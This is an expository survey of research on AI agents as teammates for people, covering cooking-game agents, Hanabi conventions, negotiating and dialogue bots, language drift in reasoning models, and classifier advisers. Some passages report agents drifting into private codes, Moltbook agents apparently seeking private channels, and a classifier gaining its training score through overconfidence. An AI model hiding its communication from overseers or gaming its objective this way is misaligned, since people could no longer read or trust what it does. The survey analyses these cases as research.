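CECP's behaviour suggests that it takes its partner into account. In one situation, it holds an onion, a nearby pot contains one onion and a pot further up contains two. If its AI partner is well trained, CECP usually drops the onion in the nearer pot, which works well if the partner brings the third. If the partner is less trained, CECP tends to walk to the other pot and finish it. In the simple model, this amounts to choosing output A for a partner who can continue it and output B for one who probably can't.

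### Learning about a partner over several games

People usually work with the same assistant more than once, so an agent can learn their habits. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that receives a record of up to five recent games with its current partner and uses it to predict what an agent trained specially for that partner would do. The agent's parameters stay fixed, so it adapts only through the record, much as a chatbot can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

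In their human study, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four agents, all in Coordination Ring. The table compares the average scores with those from simulated partners in the same kitchen. The imitation agent copies the same specially trained agents as CooT but has no record of earlier games.

| Agent | With simulated partners | With people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
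| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Imitation agent | 26.2 | 51.0 |

Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Its lead over the imitation agent suggests that the record of earlier games helped, although the two networks also differ in design. Participants rated CooT's adaptivity at 3.1 and MEP's at 2.9, so they saw little difference in how much the two adapted.

Scores with simulated partners predicted these results poorly. The top three agents were too close to rank in simulation, but with people CooT scored 23 points more than HSP, which came last. HSP may have had an advantage in simulation because the test partners had hidden preferences like those it trains with.

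Other attempts at adaptation have had mixed results. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent called TALENTS estimates its partner's strategy during the game. With simulated partners in Forced Coordination, it did worse than an agent that had trained with a population. Short games may also hide the benefits of adapting, which is partly why *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, in a human study of TALENTS.

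Some gains have shown up only in simulation. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) reward agents in training for moves that lead teammates to follow up, and for steering the team towards patterns that earlier successful teams used. Their clearest simulated gains came in Pipeline, a kitchen where the cooks pass ingredients along a chain. The agent's teams beat MEP's there by about 17%, in teams of both two and three.

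Sheng and Paleja then recruited 30 people. Ten played as the agent's only teammate, and the other 20 joined it in pairs. With one human, the advantage in Pipeline persisted, at 251 points against 217. With two humans, that advantage was no longer significant, but the agent did significantly better in Forced Coordination, with 479 points against 435. In Asymmetric Advantages, the only other kitchen in the human study, there was no significant gain with either team size. With only ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

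## Machine teammates in the card game Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. Conventions in Hanabi are about what a hint means, whereas those in the cooking game are mostly about where to stand and who fetches what.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card it plays correctly, so the maximum is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, which it gets back mainly by discarding. The team loses one of its three lives when it plays a card that doesn't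 fit, and it usually scores zero if it loses all three.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to identify both the colour and the number of the 25 cards the team needs, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal content.

### One hint, worked through

Suppose Ann and Ben have just started a game, and Ann tells Ben that his second card is red. Ben can see that Ann has no red cards. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so based on the hint's literal meaning alone, his card has a 30% chance of being playable. But Ann had little reason to use a hint on this card unless Ben could play it, so he plays it. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason like this in their first game.

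Experienced players also use a move called the finesse, which needs a third player and gets two cards played with one hint. Say that nobody has played a red card yet, Ben holds the red 1 and Cara holds the red 2. Ann tells Cara that her card is a 2. Ben sees that Cara will take this to mean "playable" and lose a life by playing the card too early. Ann's hint only makes sense if Ben has the red 1, probably as his newest card, so he plays that card before Cara plays her 2.

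A newcomer can work out both of these conventions by asking why Ann gave the hint. Self-play also produces arbitrary conventions, as it did in the cooking game. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play your leftmost card". Two copies of an agent can use this code even when the leftmost card isn't blue. A person who got the same hint would focus on the blue cards and might play one of those.

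Researchers detect private codes with the same comparison that Kang and colleagues made in the cooking game. They compare an agent's average score with a copy of itself (self-play) to its average score with partners it did not train with (cross-play). Those partners may be from other training runs of the same method or from unrelated methods. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report in *Off-Belief Learning* that SAD, a strong self-play agent, scores 23.97 with a copy of itself and 2.52 with SAD agents from other runs.

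### How much people read into hints

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure these inferences. For each card a player plays, they calculate the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In one of their examples, the hints show that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Once the player rules out copies visible elsewhere, eight possible cards remain, and three of them fit. The literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If plays like this fail less often than that, the partner's choice of moves must have carried extra information.

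In 425 games between people on an online Hanabi site, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicts. The site's community publishes a system of conventions, so the difference is probably smaller for casual players. For pairs of simple rule-based agents, plays failed 0.6 points more often than predicted. Those agents mostly played cards they knew to be safe, so their failure rate could hardly differ from the prediction.

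Fukushima and colleagues also analysed older games in which 228 people played with one of three AI agents, drawn at random for each game. Two of the agents choose hints by considering what they want the person to do next. The third, called Outer, gives informative hints without considering this. Going only by what the hints literally said, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three agents, between 38 and 41%. With Outer, 34.4% of these plays failed, compared with only 14.4% with one of the other agents. This is probably because people looked for intent in all of the hints, and with Outer they often found intent that wasn't there. Two participants made over half of the human plays, but the difference also appears when the same people's games with different agents are compared.

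### Training without private codes

Other-Play, a training method from 2020, relies on the five colours being interchangeable. A code that gives blue a special meaning could just as well have used red, so Other-Play trains agents to avoid habits that would fail if the partner's colours were swapped around. It doesn't remove every code, and some Other-Play agents still use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card.

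Off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues' method, prevents such codes from forming. They illustrate the problem with a small game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can use a light as a signal, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that the partner can see the animal. Self-play agents learn to use the light, but in some runs "on" means cat and in others it means dog. Pairs from different runs therefore win 10 points about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and get 5 points with a partner from any run.

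The method separates what an agent believes about past moves from what it expects of future ones. Let o be everything the agent has seen so far, and s the full situation, including the hidden cards. The agent looks for the move a with the highest value of

Σₛ P₀(s | o) Q₁(s, a)

P₀(s | o) is the probability of situation s if a fixed policy, π₀, had made all the moves so far. Q₁(s, a) is the expected score after move a if everyone then follows π₁, the new policy being trained.

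At the first level, π₀ chooses moves at random. A random player's light signal carries no information about the animal, so no code can develop. But a hint that a card is red still shows that it is red, because the rules require hints to be true. Since the agent expects its partner to play sensibly from now on, it learns to give hints that the partner can use.

The researchers first train a network to guess an agent's hidden cards as if all earlier moves had been random. During training, the agent samples a hand from this network, simulates its own move and its partner's reply with that hand, and learns from the result.

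The second level uses the finished first-level policy as π₀. First-level agents tend to give useful facts, so a second-level agent infers that a card its partner pointed out is probably worth playing. Each further level adds another step of this reasoning. Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one solution for a given π₀, so separate training runs should reach the same conventions.

The table shows average scores out of 25. The imitator in the last column is a program trained on human games.

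| Agent | With a copy | With other runs | With a human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first-level agent scores about three points lower in self-play than SAD or Other-Play, but does much better with the imitator. The fourth-level agent's self-play score is almost as high as theirs. SAD has a different network design, so its scores are not exactly comparable. The higher-level agents also take more of the kinds of risk people take. Fukushima and colleagues calculate that the literal chance of failure for the cards these agents play rises from 7.8% at the lowest level to 24.1% at the highest, yet the higher levels fail less often than the first.

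*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a Hanabi benchmark, also scores agents on how well they play with human-like programs. It leaves checking those programs in games with real people to future work.

### Equal scores and a clear preference

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two teammates: a learned Other-Play agent and SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. The researchers expected the Other-Play agent to score higher and be more popular, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

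Twenty-nine people each played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a sample of this size could have missed a modest difference. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot, which they trusted more, understood better and thought was the better player. Mental workload was the only comparison in which neither agent did clearly better, and comments suggest that Other-Play was sometimes less work because people had given up on it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

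Most of the difference came from experienced players, who rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot after each game. Novices rated the two about the same. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three strongly preferred SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, so poor scores can't explain why they disliked Other-Play.

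### A larger study with eight agents

In a later paper, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for measurements from games without people that would predict which teammates people like. They tested eight agents:

- RandomBot, which makes any legal move at random.
- SmartBot and HolmesBot, which follow hand-written rules.
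- Other-Play and Any-Play, which learned by methods intended for unfamiliar partners.
- Off-belief agents from levels 1, 2 and 4.

The study included 241 people. Each played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers analysed the last three games with each agent. Participants got a dollar for every point of their average score, which gave them a reason to care about it. After each set of games, they answered questions about the agent on a seven-point scale. The teamwork rating adds up six answers, which cover teamwork, trust, predictability, whether the person and the agent understood each other's intentions, and how well the team would do in future. The paper gives the rating's range as 0 to 35. During the games, participants could also press a button to mark their partner's last move as "questionable". The researchers deliberately gave no examples of such moves.

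Before this, the researchers ran 125 games for every pairing in a wider pool of agents. They used these games to calculate the self-play and cross-play scores and to count "dominated" moves. A move is dominated if the player has a better option whatever the partner does. They counted two kinds: discarding a card the player could know is playable, and playing a card the player could know is unplayable.

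The next table shows how closely each measure correlated with the teamwork rating. A correlation (r) of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 is none. RandomBot plays so badly that it can create a correlation almost by itself, so the last column is more informative.

| Measure | r with RandomBot | r without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score in games with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
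| Cross-play score, same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of move-and-reply pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Link between a move and the next player's move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How far moves keep one meaning across situations | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Discarding a known playable card | −0.45 | −0.20 |
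| Playing a known unplayable card | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a known playable card | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The curve fitted to the link between consecutive moves peaks in the middle, so people liked a moderate link best. The positive correlation for playing cards known to be unplayable comes from short games. RandomBot and HolmesBot lose so quickly that they seldom have enough information to make this mistake. When the researchers excluded both bots, the correlation became −0.16.

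Without RandomBot, the score a person achieved with an agent accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). Siu and colleagues emphasise that several measurements from games between AI agents predicted the rating better. This comparison needs some care because a person's score comes from a few games and depends partly on the luck of the deal, which weakens the correlation, while the AI measurements are averages over many games. The figure for same-method cross-play also leaves out the rule-based agents, and self-play score predicted the rating slightly less well than the score with people did.

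### Bad discards and questionable moves

Discarding a known playable card had the steepest relation to the rating. With RandomBot excluded, the rating was about 9 points lower for each percentage-point increase in the frequency of these discards. But the remaining agents made them on at most about 0.5% of turns in the AI games, so the fitted line predicts a difference of 4 or 5 points across the range that the study observed.

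Clicks on the button are more direct evidence that people dislike dominated moves. Of the clicks after a play, 43% were for cards the agent could have known were unplayable, while 13% of the clicks after a discard were for cards it could have known were playable. The other 87% of complaints about discards must have had different causes. People can see the agent's cards, so some may have been annoyed when it discarded a card they had tried to point out indirectly.

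None of the correlations shows what caused the ratings. There were hundreds of ratings but only eight agents, and the agents differ in many ways. Apart from RandomBot, the three off-belief agents had the most varied moves, and they were also among the most popular. Any other feature that distinguishes them would therefore correlate with the ratings too. Many of the measures also rise and fall together, so the researchers tested them one at a time.

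### Where high scores and high ratings coincided

Other-Play and Any-Play had the best cross-play scores with unrelated agents, at 16.4 and 16.1, while the three off-belief agents scored between 12.5 and 14.8. With people, the off-belief agents had higher scores and higher ratings, so a developer who chose by this kind of cross-play score would have picked a worse teammate. However, the cross-play ranking depends heavily on which agents are in the pool. Several in this pool came from the same line of research as Other-Play, which may have raised its score.

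Choosing by self-play score would have led to a better choice. The fourth-level off-belief agent had the highest self-play score of the eight, at 24.2, and the highest same-method cross-play score, at 23.9. So an agent can have a high automatic score and still be a good partner if its training has kept private codes out. Other-Play was close behind in self-play, at 23.9, so the score alone is a weak guide to how people will get on with an agent.

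SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings in this study, unlike in 2021, possibly because the participants had less experience. Most participants in 2021 rated themselves as experienced players, whereas many in 2025 had never played Hanabi. In the 2021 study, novices did not share the experts' dislike of Other-Play.

The off-belief agents were not necessarily the best teammates available. Siu and colleagues could not include agents trained on human data, because the developers of those agents had not released them. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), one such agent scored higher with a varied group of players than human experts did. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a 2021 competition with 21 human players. The winning agent, which had trained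 with an imitation of its developer's play, averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent that the paper labels "SAD off-belief".

In a more recent study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and an RL agent called Rainbow. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the cooperativity of the human partner at 4.1, Piers at 3.7 and Rainbow at 2.4. Rainbow had trained with Piers rather than with copies of itself, so self-play can't explain its low rating, but like a self-play agent, it had only one kind of partner in training. The study was designed to test questionnaires and reports these ratings without game scores, so it doesn't show whether the students played better with the partners they rated higher.

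## Dialogue agents trained by talking to each other

Agents that practise conversation with each other can develop private codes, as Hanabi agents do. But developers can give them a better start by first training them to imitate human conversations. Two research projects from 2017 did this, then used RL to improve the agents' performance on a task, and both led to tests with people.

### A guessing game for two bots

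In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) describe a game in which one bot sees a photograph and another sees only a one-sentence caption. The second bot asks ten questions, and the first answers them. After each answer, the questioner predicts y, the list of numbers that an image-recognition network produces for the photograph. Both bots then receive the same reward:

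rₜ = d(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − d(ŷₜ, y)

Here ŷₜ is the questioner's prediction after round t and d is its distance from the true list. The reward is positive if an exchange brings the prediction closer to the true list and negative if it moves the prediction further away. The reward doesn't depend on whether the bots use English.

Das and colleagues first tried the game in a toy world of 64 images, using symbols with no preset meaning. When the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it ignored the questions and identified the whole image with one symbol. With only four symbols for answers and three for questions, the bots invented a code in which the questioner used "X" to ask about colour and the answerer replied "1" for purple.

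For real photographs, the researchers first trained the agents to imitate human conversations about 68,000 images. They then introduced RL gradually, at first only in the last of the ten rounds, then in the last two, and so on. In a test with about 9,500 photographs, adding RL raised the correct photograph's average percentile rank by over 3 points. The answerer tuned with RL also gave more detail, whereas the one trained only by imitation often gave safe replies such as "I can't see".

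The tuned bots' conversations were also more useful to people who read them. Das and colleagues showed readers 16 images and asked them which one the bots were discussing. The correct image's average position in their guesses was 2.73 after a conversation between tuned bots and 3.70 after one between imitating bots. The readers only read the conversations, so the result doesn't show how well either bot would work with a human partner.

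### GuessWhich: people ask the questions

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) describes a game, GuessWhich, in which a person takes the questioner's role. The person reads the caption, questions the bot for nine rounds and then clicks on images until they find the right one. The fewer guesses this takes, the better the team has done.

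The researchers recruited online workers and paid a bonus for good guessing. Twenty-eight people played ten games each with the imitating bot, and another 28 played ten each with the tuned bot. Players needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitating bot and 7.19 with the tuned bot, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They also rated the bots about equally on six qualities, including accuracy, detail and fluency.

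Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the improvement between bots did not carry over to people. But their results from games with bot questioners complicate that conclusion. The table shows the average number of guesses for each pairing.

| Questioner | Imitating answerer | Tuned answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitating bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Tuned bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Tuning both bots reduced the number of guesses from 5.6 to 4.7, and tuning only the questioner reduced it by the same amount. Tuning the answerer reduced it by 0.3 with the imitating questioner and made no difference with the tuned one. On these images, nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the questioner, which a person replaced in the human games.

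The human games were also too few to detect an improvement as small as 0.3 guesses. The 95% margins on the two human averages are about half a guess each. Combined, they give a range for the tuned answerer's true effect from about 0.4 fewer guesses to about 1.1 more. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the tuned answerer didn't help people much, but poor evidence that it helped bots more than people, because the bots hardly gained from it either.

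The answerer may matter more in other settings. In Das and colleagues' larger test, tuning both bots worked better than tuning the questioner alone. GuessWhich used only ten sets of images, each small enough for a person to look through. People's questions may also have limited what the tuned answerer could add. Most had yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for extra detail, whereas the tuned questioner had learned to ask questions that its partner answered well.

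Having the bots ask the questions and people answer them would be a fairer test of whether the gain carries over. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest this as future work.

### Bots that negotiate

Negotiation gives a clearer comparison, because tuning made a large difference against another bot and the same tuned bots then negotiated with people. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. If the players didn't agree, both got zero.

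Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a bot to imitate them. The bot wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they tried two ways of making it a better negotiator. One was reinforcement learning, in which the bot practised against a partner and received its final score as a reward. The other was planning during the conversation, in which the bot drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of each and sent the message with the highest expected score.

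When both bots learned during RL, their messages drifted away from human language. A phrase that helps two bots reach a good deal earns the same reward whether or not a person could understand it. Lewis and colleagues prevented the drift by letting only one bot learn and by giving it one update on human conversations after every four RL updates. The other bot stayed fixed as the original model trained to imitate people.

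The next table shows how the bots did against the imitating bot and against people. Scores count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Bot | Score against imitating bot | Score against people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

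RL raised the bot's score by 1.7 points against the imitating bot but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues write that their RL bots outperformed the imitating bot in negotiations with humans, but this is true only of completed deals, where the RL bot averaged 6.4 points and the imitating bot 6.2. Leaving out failed negotiations makes a stubborn negotiator look better, because the remaining deals are the ones where its partner was willing to give way.

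The bot that combined RL with planning did best against the imitating bot but reached the fewest deals with people. People averaged 4.2 against it, compared with 5.8 against the imitating bot. A tough negotiator is supposed to leave the other side with less, so that drop isn't a fault in itself, but the two sides' combined score also fell, from 10.5 to 8.8. When the opponent was the imitating bot instead of a person, the same change of bot raised the combined score from 10.9 to 12.5. The paper gives no error margins for these averages, so the small differences between the bots' own scores against people could be chance. The bot that used planning without RL scored highest against people, which suggests that pursuing the score can help a bot with human partners too.

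The tuned bots had trained against a bot that imitated people but gave in more easily than people do. They often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked better on that bot than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. The tuned bots also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated their partners. Lewis and colleagues suspect that the bots learned this from the human conversations, where such words usually come near the end and few people reply with another demand, so the bots would predict that their counter-offer would be accepted.

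### The story of a secret language

The drift became famous through headlines such as the *Telegraph*'s "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". In the bots' shorthand, "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else" (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

Lewis and colleagues reported the drift in their paper as a training problem, along with their remedy, so the language wasn't secret. They wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and a shorthand that only bots understood was no use to them. Fear of the language didn't end the project. The bots that people talked to wrote English, and according to *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's post about the research, most participants didn't realise they were talking to a bot.

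Similar headlines appeared in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to be asking for private channels. Kahn points out that these models had finished training and no longer learned from their conversations, so they were not being rewarded for drifting away from English. They were more likely imitating science fiction and human posts. Dhruv Batra, a researcher on the 2017 project, added that the agents' training data probably included coverage of that experiment.

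### English words with changed meanings

Agents can keep writing good English while the meanings of their words shift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested a constraint that rewards agents for natural-sounding sentences. This constraint reduced the drift somewhat but didn't keep words tied to their original meanings. Adding a second constraint, which linked words to images, preserved grammar and meaning better and improved performance on the task.

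Agents and people can also draw different conclusions from the same sentence, which researchers call pragmatic drift. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) gives the example of "Mike has a hat", which trained agents took to mean that Mike has a yellow hat in situations where a person wouldn't. As in Hanabi, the message is literally true, and the misunderstanding comes from what the partner infers from it.

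Comparing an agent's sentences with human ones can miss this kind of drift, so *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) measured it in games with people. Agents described images to human listeners in 1,000 games and interpreted human descriptions in 400. Agents trained with a changing population of partners came closest to the success rate of two people playing together. More varied partners helped in the cooking game for much the same reason.

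### The negotiation game with a larger language model

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) repeated the negotiation experiment with GPT-3.5, now an old model, in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. In each round of training, the model played 500 games with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations with above-average scores. They ran up to ten rounds and tested the results in 1,175 games with people.

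This time, much of the improvement carried over to games with people. In the original game, the model's score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 with a copy of itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people, so the gain with people was about three quarters as large. In a cooperative version, where both players receive the sum of their points, the score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The gain with people was about 60% as large, partly because people had already been helping the untrained model avoid mistakes.

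Nearly all of the gain came from completing more games. The untrained model often broke the rules or invented items, and in the original game it reached a deal with people only 13.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% after training. Among games that ended in a deal, scores still rose with further training in self-play, but not in games with people. The model had learned to play the game properly, which helps with any partner, but anything else it learned about bargaining seems to have helped only in self-play.

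In the cooperative game, the trained model reached a deal in 91% of games with a copy of itself and 64% of games with people. Its conversations had grown longer, and people sometimes didn't read long messages in full and then submitted a proposal that didn't match. A copy always processes the whole message, so self-play didn't reward brevity.

Self-play helped less when the model had already been trained on the game. In one test, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on games played by GPT-4. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score in games with people from 4.2 to 5.8, but a third round cut it to 3.6. The self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 in that third round, so a developer tracking that score alone would have missed the decline in games with people.

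Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a model to adapt excessively to itself, or that better language models are less prone to this. Neither explanation rules out drift after longer training.

### Drift in current language models

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models that write out their reasoning before they answer and receive a reward only if the final answer is correct. They define the drift of a model π as

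LD(π) = Eₓ[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt x. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from P, and Eₓ averages over prompts. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of RL sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training on a fixed set of examples does. The reward depends only on the answer, so the words before it can change without lowering the score.

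The proof shows that drift can happen, and Sullivan and Koller's experiments test when it does. Models drifted more under RL than under imitation when the task required reasoning that the original model couldn't already produce. Runs with the same starting model and data also drifted in different ways, much as separate self-play runs in Hanabi settled on different codes. One model might therefore be unable to follow the reasoning of another trained on the same task. Sullivan and Koller connect this drift with the jargon that users of AI agents complain about.

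They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't establish a direct trade-off between readable reasoning and correct answers, because their measure of drift counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that reasoned in perfect English and was always right would have infinite drift. The theorem also doesn't show how much a practical limit would lower the reward.

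That work concerns a single model's reasoning. Recent studies of communication between language models mostly ask the models to invent a code. This shows what the models can do, but not what training would lead them to do. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models asked to develop a vocabulary for describing images could communicate more efficiently than in ordinary language. Models with similar designs could also independently develop codes that outsiders found hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) likewise prompts models to invent compact encodings, without giving them an initial symbol system.

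In some systems, a model's internal memory of a text is passed directly to another model, without words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the benefit as bandwidth and the drawback as the loss of a record that a bystander can read. People can't tell from a score for the finished task what was passed between the models.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing whether agents that still use words apply a term to the same events. The method allows agents to rely only on terms that pass, and repeats the test later to catch drift. This reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. The test compares agents with one another, so a person would have to take part to show whether the agents use a term as people do.

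## Classifiers that advise a human decision-maker

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, such as loans that will or won't be repaid, and it usually reports how confident it is in each answer. The person it advises makes a single choice, whether to use the AI's answer, while an AI partner in chess, Hanabi or a negotiation has to anticipate a whole series of human moves. Because there is only one human choice to allow for, researchers can calculate exactly when a more accurate AI is the worse adviser.

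### When to accept a recommendation

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues assume that a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. The person can accept the AI's recommendation at no cost or ignore it and solve the case alone. Solving costs λ points of time and effort and gives the right answer with probability a. If the AI's confidence p is an accurate estimate of its chance of being right, the average results are:

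- Accepting earns p − β(1 − p).
- Solving alone earns a − β(1 − a) − λ.

Accepting is better when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

p > a − λ/(1 + β)

The last term is an allowance for effort. A sensible person accepts advice from an AI that is slightly less reliable than they are, because it saves work. The allowance shrinks as mistakes become more serious.

In an invented example, a person is right 80% of the time, each mistake subtracts 1 point and solving a case subtracts 0.1. The threshold is then 0.8 − 0.1/2, or 0.75. There are two models to choose from, and each has lower confidence on half of the cases.

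| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the harder half | 74% | 60% |
| Confidence on the easier half | 96% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Points per harder case (person solves) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Points per easier case (person accepts) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Average team utility | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Model B helps more, even though it is less accurate. Model A's advantage on the harder cases has no effect because the person ignores both models there, while B's smaller advantage on the easier cases counts in full. If the penalty for solving a case were 0.3, the threshold would drop to 0.65. The person would then accept all of A's answers, and A would do better, by 0.70 to 0.65.

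The example also assumes that a developer has to choose between the two kinds of accuracy. A model that was 74% sure on the harder half and 100% sure on the easier half would be at least as good as B for everyone. The argument therefore matters most for classifiers with limited capacity, which can improve on some cases only by getting worse on others.

### Training for team utility

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. Log-loss rewards improvement on every case. Raising q from 60% to 74% lowers the loss, even if the person would ignore the advice either way.

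Bansal and colleagues replaced log-loss with a formula for the team's expected utility. When the classifier's confidence reaches the threshold, the case scores (1 + β)q − β. Below the threshold, it scores a constant, the amount the person earns by solving it. Small changes to the classifier can't raise a constant score, so classifiers that started out unsure of every case never improved. The researchers solved this by starting from a classifier already trained with log-loss.

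They tested the method on four real datasets: two on credit risk (FICO and German), one on whether offenders reoffend, and one on deaths in hospital (MIMIC). They also used two artificial datasets and designed one of them, Scenario1, to show the effect. In the main test, the simulated person was always right but lost 0.5 points per case, so the person scored 0.5 points per case when working alone. The table gives results for a simple linear classifier before and after retraining. "Payoff" is the average points the team would score if the person followed the acceptance rule.

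| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility (the training target) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Moons (artificial) | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
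| Scenario1 (artificial) | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six datasets, but the payoff fell on all four real ones. With a small neural network, the payoff was also lower on every real dataset.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the training target and the measure of success. It probably arises partly because their formula rewards overconfidence. With β = 1, a classifier that is right 80% of the time gets an average of 0.36 from the formula if it reports 80% confidence, but 0.60 if it reports 100% for the same answers. The person accepts the answers in both cases, so the actual payoff is 0.60 either way. A classifier can therefore raise its expected utility just by reporting higher confidence, and if that pushes doubtful cases over the threshold, the person accepts answers they should have checked. Optimising this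 automatic score, which was meant to stand in for the team outcome, made the simulated teams worse off.

On FICO, the retrained classifier learned to be uncertain about everything, which leaves every decision to the person and earns exactly 0.5. The paper treats this as a sign that some classifiers may not be worth using, since the original classifier's expected utility was below 0.5. But the original's payoff was 0.575, so by that measure it was helping.

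The researchers also simplified each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the best payoff. On new cases, this classifier raised the payoff by 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for reoffending, but lowered it slightly on both credit datasets. Even a perfect training method would have gained little on these simplified datasets. No people took part in any of these tests.

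### Advisers built around people's weak spots

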